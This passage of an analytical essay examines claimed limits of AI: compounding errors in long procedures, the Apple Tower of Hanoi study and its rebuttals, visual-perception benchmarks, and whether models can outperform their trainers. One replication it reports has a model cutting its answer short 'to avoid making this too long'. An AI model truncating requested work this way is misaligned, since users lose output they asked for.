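The last column alone shows almost no progress as systems improve from 70% to 90% per step, then a sudden leap. A score that stays at zero for years may therefore hide steady improvement that would show up if the steps were scored separately.

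Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around and ask how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it without a mistake falls to s. With a constant success rate p per step and no corrections, the answer is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 50%, a system with 99% accuracy per step can complete tasks of about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy can complete tasks of about 693. The second system is only 0.9 percentage points more accurate per step, but it can handle tasks about ten times as long.

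Real models can also become less accurate at each step as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best of the open models in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy per step had also fallen. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier answers, models made more mistakes afterwards. This happened to larger models too, but not to models that reasoned in writing before answering.

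### When the plateau belongs to the test

Scores can also level off well above zero. This may mean that systems have stopped improving, or that they have reached the test's noise ceiling.

Suppose 10% of a test's official answers are wrong and no system ever gives those answers. The noise ceiling is then 90%. If three successive systems score 81%, 88% and 89%, their error rates on the questions with correct official answers are 10%, 2.2% and 1.1%. The last system made half as many real mistakes as the one before it, even though the scores make progress seem to have nearly stopped.

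Disagreement among judges also limits the score a system can reach. Suppose 70% of judges would agree on whether each joke in a set is funny. If the answer key records the opinion of one randomly chosen judge per joke, no system's expected score can exceed 70%. Using the majority opinion of five judges raises this limit to about 84%.

To find out whether a plateau is caused by flaws in the test, experts can recheck the items that all the best systems miss. They should also recheck some that the systems got right, because an audit of failures alone can raise the scores but hardly lower them. Someone also has to confirm that every item has a solution. Researchers at Apple skipped this last check in a 2025 study that many people took as proof of a limit on AI reasoning.

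### The Apple puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers distrusted mathematics benchmarks because of contamination. People had done better on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, while models had done worse, which suggests that models had seen some of the older questions. They therefore used four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

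- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
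- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models had to list every move, and a program checked each one. Shojaee and colleagues ran 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond some size, which differed by model and puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero for all the models.

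Two other results attracted as much attention. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, accuracy collapsed at about the same size as before. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

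Gary Marcus went further in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He wrote that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957, so systems that couldn't do it after billions of dollars of investment had little chance of reaching AGI. He conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but answered that people invented computers to do such tedious work for them. That is a fair complaint about a product, but it doesn't help show that AI reasons worse than people. Shojaee and colleagues compared the models only with one another.

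### Objections and replies

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. It was written largely by the AI model Claude Opus and made four objections.

Apple's paper "The Illusion of Thinking" included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. These puzzles have no solution, but the paper counted every answer to them as a failure. The highest possible score was 0%, so these failures are not evidence that the models lack the skill. Testing the grading software with a correct solution to each puzzle would have exposed the problem, because no solution could be found for these.

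Lawsen also blamed output limits. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so 15 disks need nearly 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 allowed. But the limit alone does not explain why most models collapsed before nine disks, since 64,000 tokens are enough for 12. Lawsen acknowledged this and argued that the models were cutting their answers short. In one replication, a model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

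Third, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models may have memorized such a program, since many are on the internet, but they could still produce the method on request, so they did not lack it.

The last objection concerned Blocks World. The prompt asked for a solution with the fewest possible moves, which is much harder to find than a merely short one, although the grading software accepted any valid solution.

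Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, explaining that these needed a larger boat and were less suitable for testing planning. This understated the problem, since the puzzles had no solution. But they were right that dropping them left much of the finding intact, because models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. They also dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

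On output limits, they pointed out that the first wrong move came early, around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks and usually within the first 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten. They also reran DeepSeek-R1 with no randomness in its choice of words, and it still collapsed at eight disks. They compared letting models write programs to letting a student use software in an integration exam, where the teacher wants to see whether the student understands the method.

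The early mistakes are good evidence against a hard limit on tokens. But they are also what one would expect if a model makes a small slip now and then. With a 1% chance of error per move, half of all attempts go wrong within 69 moves, however long the full solution is. The same 1% produces something very like a collapse:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
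| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

The imaginary model in this table is the same at five disks and at ten, but each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Slips would also explain why providing the solution method didn't help, since a model that already knows the method gains nothing from reading it again.

A constant error rate is too simple, though. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that it fits the data poorly. They propose that tiny errors in how a model draws on earlier text add up as the task gets longer, and that the model writes something wrong once the total crosses a threshold. In one simple case of their formula, the accuracy on a task of length c is

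1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

where r measures the noise. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Raju and Netrapalli checked the general formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi. It fitted most of the results well, with some systematic deviations, and failed completely in one example. The errors do not depend on random word choice, so the test in which Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness doesn't count against this explanation.

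The failures on River Crossing need another explanation, because a solution of 11 moves gives small errors little chance to accumulate. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the models had seen few examples of the puzzle in training. Lawsen's point about difficulty seems at least as relevant. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives the next move, whereas other puzzles require searching through many possibilities, most of which don't lead to a solution.

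### What the reruns found

Later studies separated some of these causes. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing puzzles, ten times each. With a boat that held four, the model reliably got 100 pairs across. With a boat that held three, it struggled with four or five pairs. The 100-pair puzzle takes far more moves, so the number of moves was not the obstacle. The smaller boat leaves very few safe sequences of crossings, and the model had trouble finding one.

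The Tower of Hanoi stayed difficult even when models did not have to give a long answer. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let two models move the disks one at a time in a program that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The models did worse than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, often returning to the same positions repeatedly. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, but together the two studies make it unlikely that the length of the answer explains all the failures.

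Meyerson and colleagues then used fairly small models, without extended reasoning, to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Each call to a model included only the current position and produced one move. The software called the model repeatedly for each position, discarded answers with signs of trouble, such as a garbled format, and chose the move by vote. This can work because voting makes mistakes much rarer. If a model is right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, requiring the winning move to lead by three votes gives a 34% chance of getting through all the moves, and requiring a lead of four gives a 99% chance.

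People had designed the division into single moves, so this was a success for a model with a scaffold. It refutes the claim that such systems can't carry out long procedures reliably, but it doesn't show whether a model alone can do so in one answer.

Voting did not work as well for Checker Jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the solution method. The models made almost no mistakes on most moves but got a few specific moves wrong more than half the time. With 12 checkers on each side, OpenAI's o4-mini finished 16% of attempts using one-move calls and voting. It finished 56% when it looked eight moves ahead at the doubtful points and combined these longer predictions. With the same technique, GPT-5.2 finished 80% of attempts with 17 checkers on each side, which takes 323 moves.

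The models mostly had trouble with different moves, so Pushkin and Abbé reasonably conclude that the obstacles are specific to each model. If every model had failed at the same move, the obstacle would more likely lie in the puzzle or in something all the models share.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy still dropped sharply beyond a certain size, which varied by puzzle. They argue that true reasoning would decline gradually as puzzles grow, so an abrupt drop points to shallow pattern matching. But they also explain that a constant error rate leads to a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi, because the number of moves doubles with each disk. An abrupt drop therefore doesn't show whether a model is reasoning or matching patterns.

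The task length at which models fail has also increased greatly. In the running-total task, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps without written reasoning. In a single answer, its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, completed over 100 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

The Apple study therefore found that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long procedures when they had to write out every step and could not use tools, but it was poor evidence of a lasting barrier to reasoning.

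### Limits backed by theorems

A mathematical proof seems to be stronger evidence of a limit than a series of failed tests. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each token passes through them once. Suppose locker 4 contains the number 9, locker 9 contains the number 2, and so on, and someone asks where the chain ends. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before. Millière and Rathkopf cite theorems showing that a transformer cannot solve many problems of this type if it must answer immediately.

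Tests in which models answer without writing out their reasoning fit this. According to *Think Fast* (2026), the best models can reliably follow a chain for only five or six links. Even here the setup matters, since repeating the question raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by 20 to 28 percentage points on one benchmark and lowered it by 16 to 19 on another.

Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. After the model writes "locker 9", finding the next number is a single lookup again, and every written token gives the model another pass through all the layers. Raju and Netrapalli cite proofs that, with unlimited written steps and perfect numerical precision, some transformer can carry out without error any of the procedures they tested. So one cannot argue from the one-pass theorems that reasoning models are incapable of long procedures, although the proofs don't guarantee that training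 will produce such a transformer or that a real one will make no mistakes.

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis by Guo (2026), presents a proof of a stronger claim, that a model's architecture alone sets a maximum depth of reasoning beyond which no amount of training helps. Guo calculates this depth from the network's width and number of layers, and finds it to be between 19 and 31 steps for twelve transformers. Further training on ideal solutions recovered less than four percentage points of the lost accuracy.

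The scope of the claim depends on what counts as a step. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 carried out far more than 31 lookups and additions, so either the claim concerns a more demanding kind of step or it doesn't cover such models. Guo also recommends handing long calculations to tools, so the claimed ceiling applies to a model working alone. A system that can run code may exceed it.

A theorem about worst-case hardness can show that a task is hard for everybody, but to support a claim that AI can't match humans, it would have to show that AI can't do something that people can. For example, finding the shortest solution in Blocks World is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems for which nobody knows one. This result applies equally to people and AI. It also concerns the hardest cases and perfect answers, and Lawsen notes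 that there are fast methods that find nearly the shortest solution.

### Evidence for a lasting limit

Some patterns of failure are much better evidence of a lasting limit than others.

The failure should persist across several generations of models and across different methods of building them. Ten models that share a design and much of their training data are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Comparing which items the models fail is also useful. The Tower of Hanoi results do poorly on persistence, because combining single-move calls with voting succeeded where single answers had failed.

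A failure should also have a known cause that predicts its details. If models fail because small errors accumulate, making each step more reliable should let them finish longer tasks, and it does. If they fail because they can't search, puzzles with few safe moves should be harder than longer puzzles with many, as happened with the two boats. An explanation that can be tested this way also suggests a possible way to remove the obstacle, so a sceptic has to explain why that won't work.

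Performance should stay flat as resources are added. To check this, an evaluator could increase tokens, attempts and training separately, each by at least a factor of ten, and plot accuracy per step as well as the final score. The final score on a thirty-step task would look flat even if accuracy per step rose from 70% to 80%. Scores should also be well below the test's noise ceiling, because near it the line will be flat for every system.

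Finally, anyone who claims a limit should record the prediction in advance. A reader of the Apple study could have written in June 2025 that, before 2028, no language model would correctly list all the moves for 12 disks in more than 5 of 100 attempts, in a single answer of up to 200,000 tokens and without tools. If models kept failing, that would be much stronger evidence than an explanation somebody thought of afterwards. Anyone can also calculate Guo's horizon before testing a new model. If models with very different training all failed at the calculated depth, even with more tokens, that would be strong evidence for a limit on transformers working without tools.

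## Visual perception

Multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, can describe a photograph fluently and still fail at puzzles from children's workbooks. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) blamed a "verbalization bottleneck", in which a model translates a picture into language before reasoning about it and so loses whatever language expresses badly. On this account, a model can retain that a red car is on a road but lose the exact curve of an edge.

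In one puzzle, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. A person would follow the lines by eye. Google's Gemini 3 Pro instead described the cup's line turn by turn, lost track of it at a crossing, and matched the cup and the apple core to each other's bins.

If this explanation is right, skills that are hard to put into words should be the last to improve, and models should do better when they can answer by drawing.

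### From pixels to an answer

Taken literally, the explanation is wrong about how many of these models work. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, describe the usual steps in open models:

1. A neural network called a vision encoder turns the picture into visual tokens, each of which is a long list of numbers.
2. A further step, called projection, converts these lists into a form that the language model accepts.
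3. The language model receives the visual tokens together with the question.
4. It writes its answer one token at a time.

The model doesn't describe the picture in words until the fourth step, and a list of numbers can record the slope of a line far more exactly than a phrase can. But detail can be lost at any point. Software may shrink the picture before the encoder receives it. The encoder may keep what helps identify objects but lose their exact positions. Lan and colleagues found that visual tokens become more alike in the deeper layers of the language model, which could make small differences harder to use. When a model reasons at length in writing, it may describe a line with a phrase such as "curves down on the left", which may also fit other lines.

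Many models also lose information from video because they receive only a sample of the frames. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of frames per clip from 10 to 500, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gained 17.9 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues gave 280 of their puzzles to image generators, which had to draw the solution on the picture. The best one solved 18.3%, and none solved any of the maze or line-connecting puzzles, where drawing should have helped most. This is only weak evidence against the bottleneck, because image generators are different models and may be worse at reasoning.

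### BabyVision from January to July

BabyVision has 388 questions of 22 types. Chen and colleagues started from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, collected about 4,000 similar images, and kept a question only if two experts agreed on the answer. They don't mention removing questions that models could answer, so adversarial filtering does not explain the models' low scores.

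Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all 388 questions. The table compares them with the two best models of January 2026, tested without tools.

| Type of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 388 questions | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% |
| Counting stacked blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Mazes | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Finding identical figures | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
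| Logical patterns | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |

The comparison with children attracted attention but rests on much less data. Eighty children from one school, 20 each aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, answered only 20 of the questions during a 45-minute class. Most models scored below the average three-year-old, but Gemini 3 Pro scored above the three-year-olds and about 20 points below the six-year-olds. A 20-point gap on 20 questions is four answers, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points. The study shows that adults were far ahead of the models, but not which age group the best model matched.

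Six months later the scores were much higher. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tested several models that could write and run Python code. The page introducing its model Kimi K3 lists 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026). Moonshot employees had helped to write BabyVision, but favouritism is not an obvious worry because the company reported higher scores for two competitors than for its own model.

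Claude Fable 5 scored 3.6 points below the adults, a gap of about 14 questions. The choice of questions alone gives its score a margin of error of about 3 points, so the gap is barely distinguishable from chance.

The rise from 49.7% to 90.5% reflects both better models and the use of a new tool, Python. The page gives no BabyVision scores without Python, but it gives scores with and without it for ZeroBench, another hard visual test, on which a question counts as solved if any of five attempts is right. Python raised Claude Fable 5 from 23% to 46%, GPT-5.6 Sol from 17% to 35%, and Kimi K3 from 23% to 41%. Some of the improvement on BabyVision probably came from Python too.

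### Whether writing code counts as seeing

EvalScope's *baby vision*, a guide to running the test, shows a sample puzzle with 49 drawings of a tiger in a square grid. One tiger has no ears. A model could write a program that cuts the picture into 49 squares, compares them pixel by pixel and reports the odd one out. The same program would work on drawings of any other object, and the model could solve the puzzle without noticing that the ears are missing.

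Using code to crop and enlarge part of a picture is much like a person leaning forward to see it better. But a program that compares the squares does the part of the task that the puzzle was meant to test. One reasonable rule is to allow the model whatever the human participants were allowed, which usually means zooming but not measuring.

An evaluator can also test how much the model's own vision contributes by hiding the picture from the model but leaving it available to the model's code. The model would then have only the question and the output of its programs. If the score hardly fell, the code would be extracting most of the visual information. A sharp fall would mean that the model had been looking at the picture to decide what to measure.

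Code helps less when the answer depends on depth. Guo and colleagues tested models in Claude Code and Codex, two scaffolds for running programs, on 388 of the 522 questions in their own test (BabyVision also has 388, by coincidence). Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, and the best combination, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, reached 59.3%. Across four combinations, failures caused by a missed visual clue fell from 154 to 110, but failures caused by mistaking overlap in the picture for alignment in space only fell from 102 to 101.

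Enlarging a flat picture adds no depth to it. But people usually judge depth correctly from the same picture, so it contains the necessary clues, and the models were failing to interpret them.

### Whether the models had studied the test

EvalScope's sample also includes the answer (row 4, column 7) and a worked solution. Any developer who trained a model on the public file, deliberately or not, could have taught it all 388 answers. This makes contamination possible, but it isn't evidence that any particular developer trained on the file.

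As with the inheritance-tax questions, an evaluator could check for memorised answers by altering the puzzles, for example by moving the earless tiger to another square.

Practice on similar puzzles is harder to detect, and it can raise scores without any leak. Chen and colleagues trained a small model on 1,400 new puzzles of the same kinds, and its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. *VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gain on a different task, picking the missing piece of a photograph from four options. Training raised a small model's score from 24.5%, about chance, to 43.7%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which had no such training, scored 31% and 33%, and people scored 90.4%.

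High BabyVision scores did not carry over to Humanity's Sixth Sense, the test by Guo and colleagues.

| Model | BabyVision, with Python | Humanity's Sixth Sense, without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% | 25.5% |

Memorised answers would produce this pattern, but so would the lack of code in the second test or its different questions. New puzzles made with BabyVision's method and kept private would distinguish between these explanations.

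### HumanSightBench

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), released in November, is a larger test with 2,876 short questions about text, charts, shapes, colours, directions and numbers of objects. It tested eight models without tools and counted a question as solved if any of three attempts was right (pass@3). GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 65.6% of all questions and 27.5% of those on counting.

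Part of the gap between people and models comes from how the questions were chosen. Su and colleagues describe the questions as "human-easy by construction and model-hard by evaluation". They kept a question only if three adults, each with up to 60 seconds, all answered it correctly, and then removed questions that models had already mastered.

Both steps widen the gap. Removing mastered questions (adversarial filtering) lowers the models' scores, and requiring three correct answers raises the human score. Suppose people have a 99% chance of correctly answering each question in one half of the candidate set and a 60% chance in the other half, for an average of 79.5%. The questions that three people all answer correctly would come mostly from the easier half, and new people would average about 92% on them.

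The filtering lowered the models' scores by an unknown amount. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they do not say which models they used for the screening, what counted as mastery or how many questions they removed. They also report no overall human score. Their 65.6% figure therefore can't show how often models fail at everyday visual tasks.

Even when questions are selected because models fail them, the failures are real. GPT-6 Astra failed nearly 1,000 of these questions in all three attempts, although three adults had each solved them within a minute. On two of the questions, all four models shown gave the answer that would usually be right, every time. In one, a speech bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto", and the models answered "Grito", Spanish for "shout". In the other, a cartoon fox faces the viewer but looks to the left, and the models said it was looking at the viewer.

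The counting result needs more caution. It comes from 131 questions, so its margin of error is about 8 points. In one published example, the task is to count the rings in a picture that exactly match the colour of a marked ring. The correct answer is 106, and GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. To find them all in a minute, a person would have to count nearly two per second. The rules required removing questions that needed extensive counting, but this one evidently stayed in.

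Malagurski Törtei and colleagues had found a year earlier that GPT-5 counted correctly 94.2% of the time. They searched the web for phrases such as "five white dogs" and kept a photograph only if a counting model's result matched the number in the phrase. Neither score measures counting in general, because this screening removed photographs that a model had miscounted, while the screening in the later test removed questions that were too easy for models.

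The differences between models on HumanSightBench are more informative, and they are relevant to the verbalization bottleneck. Chen and colleagues considered following lines the skill least suited to words. On HumanSightBench's line-tracing questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28% and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 84%. On recognising contours, they scored 24.6% and 68.9%. The benchmark had only 25 line-tracing questions, and the comparison overstates GPT-6 Astra's advantage if GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models used to screen the questions. But a score of 84% on questions chosen to be hard for models is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can't keep track of a line.

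### Humanity's Sixth Sense

Guo and colleagues used 522 questions about 288 images and 234 silent video clips to test the inferences people make from a scene at a glance. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), by Elorian, which built the test with Scale AI, includes several examples. Two of them are whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf (yes, in the existing gaps) and which way the wind is blowing a flag (towards the camera). GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each got both questions wrong on all three attempts.

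Twenty people scored 93.1%, and the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. The questions were open-ended, and an answer had to meet every point on a list written in advance. Claude Opus 5 graded the answers, and when models from OpenAI and Google graded a sample of them, they agreed with it more than 95% of the time.

This gap is better evidence than the one in HumanSightBench. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and 522 passed three rounds of review. Reviewers had to agree unanimously on the answer, which raises the human score. But Guo and colleagues do not describe removing any questions because models got them right. The rejected questions mostly had debatable answers or required only sharp eyesight.

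Some of the official answers are probably still debatable. One question shows a painted landscape and asks from which side of the frame a traveller entered. The official answer is the bottom edge, but all three models said "the lower-left side", which might describe the same path. For questions about what people in a scene are thinking or feeling, Guo and colleagues say that the answer key reflects the annotators' judgement rather than the truth. On physical and spatial questions, where that problem is smaller, people still scored 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 53.6%, a 41-point gap that a few bad questions could not explain.

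The test excludes questions that a close-up would settle, so it measures more than eyesight. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to misperceiving something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced, 41% to misjudging something the picture only implied, and 5% to faulty reasoning about facts the model had right.

More reasoning did not reliably raise scores. On questions about what had happened before a picture was taken, GPT-6 Astra scored 64% at its "high" reasoning setting, 50% at the next one up and 56% at the maximum. Scores rose much more with newer models. On the whole test, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Opus 5 scored 30.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%.

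### Withholding the picture

The blind baseline for a visual test is the score a model gets without the images, and it can be surprisingly high. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model scored 42.9% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, without seeing any of them. Much of a high score on MMMU could therefore come from knowledge and guessing.

GPT-6 Astra's score on Humanity's Sixth Sense fell from 53.6% to 6.6% when Guo and colleagues withheld the images and clips. Most of its correct answers without them were to questions with two possible answers, and it got only 4 of the 522 questions right in all three blind attempts. Guessing therefore explains very little of its normal score.

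A low blind baseline shows that a model needs the picture, but not that it uses the relevant part. Lan and colleagues tested this with POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. Without an image, all seven models dropped to near chance. But when the researchers deleted a random 75% of the visual tokens, two small models lost only about 3 points. The encoder may already have spread information about each region across many tokens, so they also edited the photographs. The table shows how often models said that the object was present.

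| Model | Original photograph | Object blacked out | Whole area around it blacked out | Object replaced by another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

A "yes" in the second column may not be a visual mistake. The blacked-out shape keeps its outline, and a person who saw a glove-shaped hole on a baseball player's hand might also say there was a glove. The last column is more damaging because something else is plainly visible where the object used to be. The correct answer is "no", but the models still said "yes" in 35–63% of cases. The rest of the scene was apparently enough to suggest the missing object.

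These are fairly small open models, so the results may not hold for GPT-6 Astra. But replacing the object is a better check than withholding the whole picture, and it would suit any visual test whose answers depend on one part of the image.

### Failing to see, to know or to act

A model that answers a question about a picture wrongly may still have recognised what the picture shows. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, asked four open models factual questions about pictures of animals, plants, celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. One model recognised a pale tussock moth in a photograph but said it was native to the East Coast of North America, when it is native to Asia and Europe.

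To separate such cases, the researchers first checked recognition. A model passed if it said "yes" to the correct name and "no" to three wrong ones, which random guessing would achieve once in 16 tries. If it passed but answered the factual question wrongly, they asked again with the name included. For the plants and animals, the outcomes were:

- The model did not recognise the species in 6–26% of cases.
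- It recognised the species but got the fact wrong even when given the name in 51–64%.
- It recognised the species and knew the fact, but answered correctly only when given the name, in 13–21%.

Most errors came after recognition. The check may overstate how often the model recognized the subject, since confirming a name is easier than producing one. The researchers had also removed every question that any of the models could answer from a blank image, which left fewer questions about easily guessed facts. Even so, the result shows that a low score on knowledge questions about pictures is poor evidence of weak visual perception. The failures in the third group are closer to a visual limit, because the model had both the picture and the fact but did not connect them.

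Other mistakes come from how a model uses what it has seen. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, asked questions such as "What color is the car?" about 457 photographs in which several objects fitted the description. Five models gave a single answer 96–100% of the time. When told to list the candidates first, they still gave a single answer 10–85% of the time, depending on the model. The paper's summary says that models gave a single answer more than 95% of the time even after correctly listing the candidates, but in its results that figure is for models that had not been told to list anything.

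Marking the objects in the picture made little difference for four of the five models. When the instructions also said to inspect the objects, judge whether the question referred to only one of them, and only then decide, each model gave a single answer at most 12% of the time, so the models could evidently see the other cars. A single answer may not be a mistake, since a person might reasonably assume that the question meant the nearest car.

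Neither explanation helps much with BabyVision or HumanSightBench. Their questions require no specialist knowledge, and reviewers checked that each had one clear answer.

### Which version of the claim survives

The verbalization bottleneck is now a weak explanation for a lasting limit. Models that answer in words have become much better at following lines and contours, the tasks where the bottleneck should have caused the most trouble. Words may still be poorly suited to some visual reasoning, but that is a reason to expect models to be inefficient at it rather than to fail permanently.

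The claim that no model with code can match adults on puzzles like BabyVision's is close to refuted. A score of about 94% from Claude Fable 5 or a newer model on a set of private puzzles could settle the question. The ZeroBench scores suggest that in July no model could have matched adults on such puzzles without code.

A much better supported claim is that no model tested by November 2026 matched ordinary adults at judging what fits, which way things face, how far away they are and what people are doing in everyday scenes. Using code narrowed the gap but did not close it. The claim covers only existing systems, and neither Humanity's Sixth Sense nor HumanSightBench included GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus gained 21 points over three versions, so the claim could soon be out of date.

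To measure the gap, an evaluator could randomly select photographs taken in homes, streets and workplaces, have people write questions about them, and discard only the questions with unclear answers. Models and people who didn't write the questions would then answer all the remaining ones, including those that everyone finds easy.

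## Whether systems can surpass the people who train them

People wrote the answer keys for the visual tests, and the models that took the tests had learned from text and pictures that people made. A common argument holds that systems that depend on people in this way can't surpass them. Its oldest form comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

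The newer form of the argument is that a model can't be better than the people who train it. On this view, a model that learns by copying human examples can at best copy them perfectly, and one that learns to produce what human raters like can at best agree with the raters perfectly.

### Samuel's program and the argument with Wiener

In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described a checkers program that had learned to play better than he did. He gave it the rules, a way to look several moves ahead, and a list of features that might matter, such as control of the centre. For most of these features, he did not tell it how much they mattered, or even whether they were good or bad.

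Samuel's checkers program scored a position by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding the results. It then got a second score for the same position by looking ahead, much as Deep Blue later did. The second score was usually more accurate, so the program adjusted its weights to bring the first score closer to it. After eight to ten hours of play, the program was better at checkers than Samuel.

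The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Science* in May 1960 that machines can and do go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this can make them dangerous. In a rebuttal published in *Science* that September, Samuel insisted that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in".

Samuel was right that his program had only the goals he gave it. But he didn't know the weights that made it a good player, so he gave it a way to find them. Those weights were already "in" the program only in the limited sense that anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic already knows every prime number. Lovelace's sentence remains true in the same sense, but it sets no limit on skill, since people can order a machine to search for something they don't know.

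### Averaging out the teachers' mistakes

Samuel's program could learn from the game itself, but even a model that only copies people can beat them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next character in records of human chess games. Three models learned only from players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively.

The result depended on a setting called temperature. If the model gives a move the probability p, then at temperature T it plays that move with a probability proportional to

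p^(1/T)

At a sampling temperature of 1, the model imitates the full mix of players, including their blunders. Near 0, it almost always plays the move it predicts to be most common. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position and the other 60% split evenly among six mistakes. A model that imitates these players accurately would play the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1 and almost every time near 0.

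At T = 0.001, the first two models earned ratings of about 1,500 in games against a chess program. A player rated 1,500 should take about 95% of the points against one rated 1,000. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also proved that, in an idealised version of the problem, no model can beat its best teacher at T = 1. The gain came from the voting, much as formulas beat clinicians partly by removing the clinicians' day-to-day inconsistency.

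The third model did not surpass the players it learned from. Its training games were less varied, and the researchers suspect that stronger players' mistakes are less random. A player rated 1,000 may resemble one rated 1,500 who makes many mistakes, but a player rated 1,500 doesn't resemble one rated 2,000 who makes mistakes. When most of the players make the same mistake, the low-temperature model makes it every time, as a majority vote would. The researchers say that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

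### Weak labels for a strong model

A teacher can also be useful without being very good, if the student already has most of the ability. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with a small model in the role of the human teacher:

1. They trained a model at about the level of GPT-2 on correct answers to a task.
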